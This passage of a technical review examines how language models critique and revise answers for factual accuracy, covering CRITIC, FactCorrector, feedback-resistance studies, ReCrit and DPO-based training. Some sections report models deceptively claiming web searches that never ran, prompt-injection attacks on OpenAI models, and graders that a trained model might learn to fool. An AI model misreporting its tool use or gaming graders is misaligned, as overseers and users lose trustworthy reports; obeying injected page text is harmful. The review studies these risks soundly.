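| InstructGPT, TriviaQA | 64.4 | 71.2 | 72.7 |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | 34.9 | 37.3 | 38.7 |
| ChatGPT, AmbigNQ | 52.0 | 60.4 | 62.0 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 63.7 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 37.9 | 40.3 |

Answering from memory and then searching for evidence to check the answer beat searching only before answering in every row. It also did about as well as searching both before and after, so the first search added little when the answer was critiqued afterward.

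This favours critique, but ReAct was a weak baseline. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT scored nine points lower with ReAct than from memory, which suggests that the search results often led it away from an answer it knew. Much of CRITIC's 11.8-point gain over ReAct on that test therefore only recovered the accuracy lost by searching first. These models also hadn't been trained to search. OpenAI has since trained its models to browse, so the advantage of searching after answering may well be smaller now.

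### FactCorrector

CRITIC was built for short answers, and its critiques are written in ordinary prose. In a long answer, one page may be relevant to several claims, and different pages may disagree about the same claim. In *FACTCORRECTOR*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) tried to show the reviser more clearly how the claims and evidence relate.

FactCorrector splits an answer into claims and replaces pronouns and incomplete names so that each claim makes sense on its own. It then retrieves passages for every claim. A model estimates whether each passage supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it, and how likely that relation is. The model also compares the passages with each other in the same way. The results form a network, which a program uses to calculate the probability that each claim is true.

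Every claim starts with a 50% probability of being true. It counts as true if the evidence raises that probability, false if the evidence lowers it, and unverified if there is no relevant evidence and the probability stays at 50%. The reviser receives the false claims, each with the passages that support or contradict it, and the unverified claims, marked for removal. The loop repeats until the answer reaches a target for factual precision or stops improving.

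An earlier method, RAC, corrects each claim using only the passages retrieved for that claim. In the Senator Hale example, a page retrieved to check his years in the Senate might also mention Bowdoin. FactCorrector could use that page as evidence against the claim about Pennsylvania, but RAC would not.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared FactCorrector with RAC, CRITIC and two simpler methods. In one, a model corrected the answer from memory. In the other, the model used passages retrieved for the question as a whole, without a claim-by-claim critique, which tests whether the critique improves on retrieval alone. The answers to correct were 183 biographies by ChatGPT, 200 answers to history questions by Llama 3.3, and 200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The study reports that FactCorrector improved factuality more reliably than the other methods on all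 the datasets. In the study's example, the precision of one short answer rises from 0.42 to 0.93, with one false claim remaining.

There is reason to be careful with this result because FactReasoner, the tool that measured the improvement, is also FactCorrector's critic. FactCorrector keeps a revision only if the precision measured by FactReasoner goes up, so an answer's score can hardly fall, even if its accuracy does. The competing methods do not have this advantage. The corrected answers in the Reddit dataset also came from FactCorrector. Human raters or an independent checker would provide a much better test.

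### Sources in conflict

A simplified version of the network shows how FactCorrector weighs sources that disagree. Suppose that every source is reliable and that we ignore the links between sources. If *p* is the estimated probability that a passage supports or contradicts the claim, the odds that the claim is true are

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \prod_{\text{supporting}} \frac{p}{1-p} \;\times \prod_{\text{contradicting}} \frac{1-p}{p}$$

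Take the claim that Hale graduated from the University of Pennsylvania.

| Evidence | Odds that the claim is true | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | Unverified |
| One article contradicts it (*p* = 0.9) | 1 to 9 | 10% | False |
| The article, and one page that supports it (*p* = 0.8) | 4 to 9 | 31% | False |
| The article, and two pages that support it (*p* = 0.8 each) | 16 to 9 | 64% | True |

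Two weaker pages outvote one good article. That would be reasonable if the pages were independent, but one may have copied the other. The full method can give an unreliable source less weight, and it considers agreement between sources. But two pages with the same mistake also agree, so agreement alone cannot show whether they are independent.

The verdicts are also more definite than the evidence. A claim at 51% counts as true and one at 49% as false, so in practice "unverified" means that the search found nothing, not that the sources disagree. For a disputed date, the best correction might be to give both dates and say who supports each. The reviser could do this for claims labelled false, because it sees the passages on both sides, but it isn't warned when a claim narrowly passes.

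### True claims without a source

RARR keeps a claim unless evidence contradicts it, while FactCorrector removes claims that it cannot verify. This difference matters more as generators improve, because most claims that a search fails to confirm will then be true.

Suppose a set of answers contains 100 claims, 90 of them true. The search confirms 72 of the true claims and finds nothing about the other 18. It contradicts six of the false claims, which the reviser corrects, and finds nothing about the other four. An automatic checker that uses the same search engine then measures precision as the share of claims for which it finds support.

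| Version | Claims | True claims | Real precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90 | 90% | 72% |
| Contradicted claims corrected, unverified claims kept | 100 | 96 | 96% | 78% |
| Contradicted claims corrected, unverified claims deleted | 78 | 78 | 100% | 100% |

Deleting the unverified claims removes four false ones and 18 true ones. Real precision rises by four points, but measured precision rises by 22, since the checker never gave the 18 true claims any credit. The usual measure of recall does not reveal the loss either. FactCorrector's version counts supported claims up to a fixed number, and there are 78 of those whether or not the reviser deletes the rest. (The study also measures comprehensiveness, which might register it.)

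Deletion may still be right for medical advice, where one false claim can do more harm than several missing details. For a biography, the reviser could keep the detail and note that it found no source, though too many such notes would make the text tiresome to read.

How often the search misses evidence for a true claim depends heavily on which sources the critic searches. The open web contains far more information than Wikipedia, the only source Min and colleagues' checker used, but also more pages that are wrong.

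### Searches that fail and pages that mislead

A critic may also cite evidence it never retrieved. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the browsing tool was switched off or returned errors. Answers were deceptive about this 61% of the time for o3 and 11% of the time for gpt-5-thinking. A critique that cites a search that never happened is worse than one written from memory, because the reader will trust it more.

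Newer models do this less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the model gets a task that normally requires a search but has no search tool. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A program that runs the critic could record the searches itself and reject any critique that cites a page the critic did not open, so that it would not have to rely on the model's honesty.

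Web pages can also contain text written to manipulate a model, known as a prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on OpenAI's models in coding and computer tasks. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. The attacks were meant to cause harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments, so these figures do not measure how easily a page could persuade a critic to approve a false claim. That may be easier, since the page could state the falsehood without giving the model any instructions.

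### OpenAI's grader with web access

OpenAI checks claims in this way on a large scale. According to the GPT-5 card, a language model with web access checks for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. To test this grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

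In a chart from the same OpenAI card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the grader marked as wrong 4.5% of claims from gpt-5-thinking, 9.6% from gpt-5-main, 12.7% from o3 and 12.9% from GPT-4o. If the grader marks 13% of claims as wrong and people mark fewer, they can disagree about 25% of all claims only if they almost never mark the same claim as wrong. The claims that people checked were therefore probably harder, or more often false, than those in ordinary answers, in which case the 75% agreement is not a good estimate of how often the grader is right about ordinary claims. Because OpenAI examined only the disagreements, it also would not have noticed errors that the grader and the people both missed.

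The chart does show that models with search still leave errors for a critic to find, since all four models could browse the web and the grader still objected to some of their claims. It also shows that gpt-5-thinking did not improve just by making fewer claims. It made 7.2 correct claims per answer, compared with 7.7 for o3. Given the error rates, that works out to about 0.3 false claims per answer for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3.

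For biographies and other long answers to public test questions, OpenAI used a second grading system. The model o3 first listed the relevant claims in an answer. Separate runs of o3 then took up to ten claims at a time, along with the original question and answer, and browsed the web to mark each claim true, false or unsure. Including the full answer helps with claims that lose their meaning when separated from it, but it also risks anchoring the grader's judgments.

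By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. Because o3 graded both models' answers, any bias in favor of its own answers would have lowered its measured error count, so the real gap may be larger.

OpenAI presents these graders as measurement tools. The GPT-5 card also mentions training the models to browse well and to make fewer errors from memory, but it doesn't connect the graders to that training. If the graders were used in training, the models could learn to make errors that the graders miss, and the graders' error rates would then be too optimistic.

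### Error rates in 2026

OpenAI's tests now concentrate on difficult prompts, so its recent results do not show how often ChatGPT makes errors in normal use. In August 2026 it updated the models behind ChatGPT and tested them, using a grader that had web access, on three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower error rates on all three sets than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions, but by about 30% on the other two sets.

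The conversations with reported errors were chosen for the mistakes of older models, so a new model with different weaknesses would look better on them than it really is. This bias cannot fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, because the model improved by about the same amount on the other two sets.

When OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it compared the model with GPT-5.5 using only conversations with reported errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the new model repeated the reported error significantly less often but made only slightly fewer errors overall. New errors had apparently replaced many of the old ones. Testing a critic by checking whether a known error has disappeared could be misleading for the same reason.

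OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol on such conversations and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported error. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, where the model has the least time to check its own work.

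## How well models act on a critique

A correct critique does not help if the reviser ignores it, and it can do harm if the reviser makes the rest of the answer worse while following it. To test the reviser separately from the critic, researchers give it feedback they know to be correct, or very nearly correct, and examine how it changes the answer.

### Redoing a wrong step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding an error separately from fixing it. They had Google's PaLM 2 solve puzzles, such as putting words in alphabetical order, step by step, and then marked the first wrong step in each solution. Models were bad at finding that step. Even the best, GPT-4, was right only 53% of the time.

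A program then cut each solution off just before the marked step and had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue from there. PaLM 2 received no written critique, so nothing in its input described the mistake. For comparison, the program also cut solutions off at a random step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
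|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Matching brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

(The program could spoil right answers because some solutions reach the right answer despite a wrong step.)

Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in self-correction is finding the mistake. Giving the model the mistake's true location helped, but between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Some of those solutions may have gone wrong again later, since the program went back only once. The rates at which right answers became wrong are also rough, because most puzzles had only about 45 right answers. At the rates for the shuffled-objects puzzles, the method would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99%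 to 92.8%.

### Ten rounds of feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback closer to a written critique. Three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, answered questions on maths, science and general knowledge. When an answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake and suggested how to approach the question. It was given the right answer and, for some tests, a full solution. It was told not to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The model then tried again, with access to all its earlier attempts and feedback, for up to ten rounds.

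Accuracy cannot fall in this setup, as in Huang and colleagues' runs with the answer key. It usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, the accuracy of an ideal model that takes in all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, even the best models ended 15–25% below the target. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they ended 3–8% below it.

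Detailed feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, compared with 46.6% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%.

The lower GPQA figure is strange because each question has only four options, so a model that crossed off every rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it knew no science. Jiang and colleagues report that on multiple-choice questions the models often kept choosing the same one or two options. This is good evidence that models fail to use feedback even when doing so is trivially easy.

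Jiang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify why Claude had still not solved some problems after ten rounds. Its labels matched those of human annotators 96% of the time. The table omits a small "other" category.

| Test | Claude 3.7: resisted good feedback | Claude 3.7: poor feedback | With extended thinking: resisted good feedback | With extended thinking: poor feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
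| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 64.6% | 28.0% | 62.8% | 30.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.4% | 25.0% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| GPQA | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of the problems that remained, which may have been few. The GPQA percentages for extended thinking are consistent with a total of just seven problems. The feedback was also sometimes poor, even though its writer knew the answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) similarly reports that models struggle to locate the mistake in a wrong maths solution even when they have the correct solution for comparison.

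### Hints about facts

TriviaQA is the closest of these tests to factual recall, but its result is hard to interpret. The critic had the answer but could only give hints. If a model never learned who wrote an opera, for example, hints about the composer's nationality and century do not help. Some of the 72% may therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than resistance to feedback.

A grounded critique normally includes the correct fact, so the reviser only has to copy it. Jiang and colleagues did not test this task, which is much easier, so their figures probably overstate how often a reviser would fail at it.

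The answer key can also be wrong. In one of the study's examples of resistance, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It chose wheat and mentioned the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. GPT-4.1 mini's feedback pointed to a different crop, but Llama repeated its answer. Histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so Llama's answer was probably correct. If it had switched to the crop in the answer key, the test would have counted the change as a success.

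### Why models repeat wrong answers

One possible cause is confidence. Jiang and colleagues measured it by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those that agreed. If *P(Cᵢ)* is the estimated probability of group *i*, the "semantic entropy" is

$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\log P(C_i)$$

The entropy of a model's sampled answers is zero when all the samples agree and rises as they spread over more answers. Feedback fixed almost none of the wrong answers when entropy was low, but 40–80% of them when it was high. Jiang and colleagues ruled out overconfidence as a cause of resistance to feedback in an early version of the abstract, but in the published version they conclude that confidence predicts resistance.

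The finding may be partly circular, because the study defines confidence using 50 samples that the model produced after seeing the feedback. A model that ignores feedback will keep giving the same answer and so score as confident.

Other explanations fit the results less well. On PopQA, another test of factual recall, Llama 3.3's improvement in accuracy did not vary consistently with how well known the person or thing in the question was. The number of reasoning steps a problem required made little difference, and different models kept failing on different questions. The models' own accounts did not explain the failures either. When asked, their answers indicated that they understood the feedback more than 95% of the time, but they often failed to use it.

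Making the models' word choices more random in each round had little effect. A better remedy was to generate 25 answers, discard any the model had already tried, and pick one of the rest. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, though not to the target. The method only works when someone knows the earlier answers were wrong.

### The critic's share of the failures and the reviser's

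Tyen and colleagues attribute failed self-correction to the critic, as do Kamoi and colleagues in their survey, while *Feedback Friction* attributes failures to the reviser. The two views are compatible because they concern different critics. A model criticising its own work misses many errors, so the reviser isn't told to fix them. When the critic knows the correct answer, most of the remaining failures must come from the reviser.

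Suppose a reviser fixes 80% of the errors that a critic describes correctly. The table follows 100 wrong answers with two made-up critics.

| Critic | Errors described correctly | Errors fixed | Left because of the critic | Left because of the reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks from memory | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Knows the answer | 95 | 76 | 5 | 19 |

The reviser is equally good in both rows, but it causes a sixth of the remaining errors in the first and most of them in the second. If you start with the first critic, a better critic still helps more than a better reviser.

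Some models revise considerably better than the AIME results suggest. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revision with and without outside feedback on deliberately corrupted answers and more natural examples.

| Reviser | Spoiled answers: fixed without feedback | Spoiled answers: fixed with feedback | Natural examples: fixed without feedback | Natural examples: fixed with feedback |
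|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

The large model fixed most problems that were pointed out to it, but it would have fixed many of them anyway. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Łojek and colleagues, 2026) mentions repeated sampling, corrected formatting and extra computing time as reasons besides feedback why accuracy can rise over several rounds. All three could have contributed to the gains over ten rounds in *Feedback Friction*.

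### Revising research reports

When revising a long text, a model also has to leave alone whatever the critique doesn't cover. *Detect, Critique, Refine* tells its reviser to change as little as possible. Deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, show what can happen when a reviser changes more than it should. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five of these agents write reports, and a language model compared each report with a list of points that experts thought it should cover. A simulated user then asked for one missing point, and the agent revised the report.

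In the table, a damaged point is one that the revised report covers less well or not at all. Citation support is the share of cited claims that their sources support. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over three question sets.

| Agent | Requested points fully added | Earlier points damaged | Change in coverage | Change in citation support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | −5.9 | −14.5 |
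| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | −10.1 | −19.5 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | −8.5 | −6.9 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | −5.0 | n/a |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | +0.3 | −4.8 |

The agents nearly always made the changes the user asked for, but four of the five reports covered less afterwards. Some of the apparent decline may come from inconsistent grading, since the judge scores each version separately. But random inconsistency would not lower coverage in almost every report.

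Requests about formatting, which should not affect the content, damaged 14–28% of the earlier points. When the user asked only for the report to be reflected on and revised, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. Readers could verify less of what the revised reports contained, but the reports were not necessarily less accurate, because a claim can be true without a citation.

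Further rounds of revision also undid earlier fixes. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of the user's requests after one revision, but only 66% of all the requests so far after three, even though the earlier requests were still available to it. Agents did less damage when one message contained several requests, which is a reason to send a reviser all the critiques together.

Chen, Li and colleagues tried two remedies on 75 questions. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a step-by-step editing plan. In the second, a separate model with a search engine made the revision. The results below are for requests to add a missing point.

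| Agent | Remedy | Earlier points damaged | Change in coverage | Change in citation support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | None | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Editing plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | None | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu | Editing plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

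Both remedies protected the content, but the separate reviser made citations worse for both agents, which is a poor tradeoff for factual writing. A stricter remedy would be a program that lets the reviser edit only the passages criticized and copies the rest unchanged. This would prevent most accidental damage, but the unchanged text might then contradict the correction, as in the Senator Hale example.

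The agents mostly used small models from 2025, and newer models may preserve more of a report. The study includes only a small test with a stronger model, which isn't enough to show whether they do.

### Giving way to a wrong critique

A reviser that follows every critique will also follow the wrong ones. Take the hypothetical critic from earlier, which catches 80% of false claims and wrongly objects to 10% of true ones. In a text with 10 false claims out of 100, it makes eight correct objections and nine wrong ones. If accepting a correct objection always fixes a false claim and accepting a wrong one always makes a true claim false, a reviser that accepts all 17 leaves the text with 11 false claims, one more than it had before.

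| Reviser | Accepts correct objections | Accepts wrong objections | Claims fixed | Claims ruined | False claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Resists half of everything | 50% | 50% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Tells good objections from bad | 90% | 30% | 7.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

Making the reviser reject more objections indiscriminately reduces fixes and new errors in the same proportion, so it cannot make this critic useful. The reviser has to judge which objections are right.

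In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change right answers under pressure. A model answered a science question, received a comment on its answer, and then answered again. The comments challenged the answer, asked the model to check it, or approved of it, but none contained any information about the question. The counts below are for Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba, and are converted from the published percentages.

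| Test | Questions | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 200 | 132 | 1 | 3 |
| TRQA (biomedicine) | 172 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| EarthSE (earth science) | 250 | 145 | 3 | 5 |

On TRQA, Qwen3-max abandoned about 14% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%. Across all three tests, it lost 16 right answers and gained 16, so the comments did not change its total score.

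This is weak pressure. If the test used the same mix of comments as the training, only some of them challenged the answer, and none gave the model a reason to think it was wrong. A false critique with a specific date and a citation to a real-looking page would probably succeed more often. On the other hand, some answers might have changed on a second attempt without any comment.

### Rewarding the right changes

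Xu and colleagues also trained smaller models to decide when to change an answer. Rewarding only a correct final answer treats a model that fixed its mistake the same as one that was right all along, and a model that abandoned a right answer the same as one that never knew it. ReCrit instead bases the reward on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
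| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

These numbers encourage some caution. Let *p* be the probability that the first answer is right, and suppose the model has an alternative that must be right if the first answer is wrong. Changing the answer gains 1.1 points if the first one was wrong and loses 1.6 if it was right, so it pays only when

$$1.1\,(1-p) > 1.6\,p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p < 0.41$$

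If only the final answer were rewarded, changing an answer would increase the expected reward whenever *p* was below 0.5. The penalty for keeping a wrong answer has to remain small. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.4, the model corrected fewer wrong answers and abandoned more right ones.

Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.40% to 55.59% for Qwen3.5-9B. Since the comments contained no information, the models had learned to reconsider their own answers rather than to weigh what a critic tells them. All the questions had definite answers, so nobody knows whether the method would work on open-ended writing such as a biography.

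The next table shows the 9B model's results as the parts of the method are added one at a time. The middle columns are shares of all questions.

| Version | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers abandoned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| Reward based on both answers | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.12% |
| With the weights above | 7.27% | 2.17% | 51.24% |
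| With more weight on the second response | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
| With a separate model to settle the final answer | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

Rewarding the final answer alone made the model change its answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, with no benefit. Rewarding the transition between answers taught it to make mostly good changes. The last step, in which a second model reads the candidate answers and picks one, is more doubtful. Before this step, the trained model abandoned 3.6% of its right answers, compared with 5.9% for the untrained model. Adding the step made the system more accurate than any other version, but it also raised the share of right answers abandoned to 9.8%, the highest of any version.

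## Training on revised answers

Developers can make a correction last by training the generator on the revised answer. Early work on this method aimed to improve general quality, not factuality. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), people wrote feedback on a model's summaries, a model revised them, and the generator learned to imitate the revisions. This worked better than imitating human summaries, even though the human summaries were better, perhaps because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, extended the method to code and kept a revised program only if it passed its tests. A small model trained on these programs solved 36% of a set of programming problems on its first try, compared with 22% after training on the reference solutions. *Constitutional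 AI* (2022) replaced human feedback with the model's own. The model criticised and revised its answers to harmful prompts according to written principles, then trained on the revisions.

Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*, trained Llama 2 on human explanations of factual errors. The questions required several facts to answer. For example, one asked whether the voice of the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* was still alive, and a model answered that the voice was Robin Williams and that he was still alive. Annotators corrected the answer (Williams died in 2014), named the type of error and explained which step was wrong. They did this for more than 2,000 answers, and Llama 2 learned to produce all three kinds of feedback.

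On questions like the one about the Genie, accuracy barely moved, from 60.4% to 60.8%. On a second set, which asked whether sentences about sport were plausible, it rose from 59.7% to 74.7%. The corrected answers were apparently enough to produce this gain without the explanations. When Joshi and colleagues left the explanations out, accuracy went from 61.6% to 61.1% on the first set and from 75.5% to 79.5% on the second. With about 200 questions in each test, neither of these differences means much.

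The trained model was also a poor critic. It flagged every wrong answer to the first kind of question and about 71% of the right ones. Its verdicts were correct 89.5% of the time, but 85.7% of the answers were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

### The preference loss

Imitation shows a model a good answer, but not how it differs from a bad one. Preference training uses both. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, applied to factual errors. For a prompt *x* with a better answer *y_w* and a worse answer *y_l*, training reduces the loss

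$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

averaged over all the pairs. Here π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before this stage. The difference between their logarithms, *d*(*y*), therefore measures how much more or less likely the answer has become. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy, and a larger β keeps it closer. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), turns β times the gap between the two values of *d* into a number between 0 and 1, which DPO treats as the probability that *y_w* is the better answer.

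The table works through three cases with β = 0.1.

| Probability of the better answer | Probability of the worse answer | Value of σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Doubled | Halved | 0.535 | 0.626 |
| Halved | Quartered | 0.517 | 0.659 |

In the last row, the loss falls even though the better answer has become less likely, because DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers' likelihoods. Several of the methods below first train the model to imitate the better answers, which pushes it more directly towards writing them.

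The loss also treats each answer as a whole. If a biography with eight true claims and two false ones is preferred to a biography with five of each, training favours the two false claims along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the true sentences of the better answer and the false sentences of the worse one.

Another remedy is to make the two answers nearly identical. If they match up to the point of a correction, the shared text adds the same amount to both values of *d* and cancels out. *EAVer* (2026) trains a fact-checking model on such pairs, which contain the same searches and notes and differ only in their verdicts. Of the 794 pairs, 405 correct the model for accepting a false claim and 389 for rejecting a true one. Training on only the first kind could have taught it to reject every uncertain claim, much like Joshi and colleagues' model.

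Training on pairs of answers also requires deciding which answer is better. According to *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), human raters often prefer fluent or confident answers that are wrong, so the paper's method swaps the labels on such pairs. *FLAME* (2024) uses a separate factuality score for prompts that ask for facts. For summaries, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several automatic measures, none fully reliable, to choose pairs.

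### Training the FENCE critic

*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a trained critic, web search, revision and DPO. The critic, FENCE, is a version of Llama 3 8B that reads a claim and documents, writes a critique and then labels the claim as supported, contradictory or unverified.

Its training data came from public collections in which people had judged claims against documents. Most of these included a verdict but no explanation, so Llama 3 70B wrote ten critiques of each claim, each followed by a verdict. If any verdict matched the human one, the team kept the critique that came with it. Otherwise, they discarded the example. This process produced critiques for 77% of the examples.

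A matching verdict can come with a wrong explanation, especially with ten attempts and usually only two possible human verdicts. The team therefore checked 45 critiques by hand and found 43 accurate, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

The original documents were mostly news stories and Wikipedia articles. To prepare FENCE for a wider range of documents, the team searched for more evidence using Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. They kept the new documents only if Llama 3 70B's verdict based on them again matched the human one.

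They tested the critic on ten collections of human-labelled claims. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the critic's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims.

| Critic | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 66.4% |
| Trained on human verdicts only | 71.8% |
| Trained on verdicts and critiques | 73.7% |
| FENCE (verdicts, critiques and extra documents) | 74.7% |
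| MiniCheck | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% |

Learning to write critiques made the verdicts slightly more accurate. But MiniCheck, the small detector from Detect, Critique, Refine, did equally well without writing any. A written critique's advantage is that a reviser can use it, but this test does not measure that benefit.

### Editing familiar facts and removing unfamiliar ones

In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the generator writes a biography of Ted Thompson, an American football executive. The first passage calls him a coach and gives his birth date as April 17, 1953. Llama 3 70B splits the passage into claims, and the system searches for evidence on each. The sources describe Thompson as a player and executive, and one gives his birth date as January 17, 1953.

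Before any correction, the system asks the generator whether each of the two false claims is factual, without showing it any documents. The generator can reply "true", "false" or "unknown". If it replies "unknown", the system treats the fact as unfamiliar and removes the claim. Otherwise, the generator uses the critique to edit the claim.

| Claim in the draft | Evidence | FENCE's verdict | Familiar to the generator? | Revision |
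|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson is a coach | He was a player and an executive | Unverified | Yes | Changed to "player and executive" |
| He was born on April 17, 1953 | He was born on January 17, 1953 | Contradictory | No | Date removed |

The revised biography omits the date of birth even though the critic has found the correct date. In the example, the draft's precision rises from 52% to 69%. The generator then continues from the revised passage, so the old errors don't influence the next passage. The system revises up to three claims in each of the first three passages.

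The familiarity check has a weakness because it tests the false claim instead of the correct one. A generator that is confident Thompson was born in April will reply "true". The system then treats the fact as familiar and puts January 17 into the training text, even though the generator may never have learned that date. A better test would be to ask the generator for his date of birth several times and check whether the correct one ever comes up.

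For each prompt, the generator writes five drafts, which gives ten answers once the system has revised them. FENCE scores all ten by precision. The generator first learns to imitate the top *k* answers. DPO then pairs each of these with every answer that scored lower. With *N* drafts, the number of pairs per prompt is

$$\binom{2N}{2} - \binom{2N-k}{2}$$

With *N* = 5 and *k* = 3, the best setting the team tried, this gives 45 − 21 = 24 pairs per prompt, or up to 9,600 pairs from the 400 training prompts. Many of these compare a revision of one draft with a different draft or that draft's revision. The two answers in such a pair can differ in length, style and choice of facts as well as in accuracy, so the training signal is less precise than if each answer were compared with its own correction.

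### The risk of teaching unfamiliar facts

The reason for deleting a correct date is that training a model on facts it doesn't know can damage its recall of facts it does know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this with a version of Google's PaLM 2 and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. They then trained copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested them on other questions.

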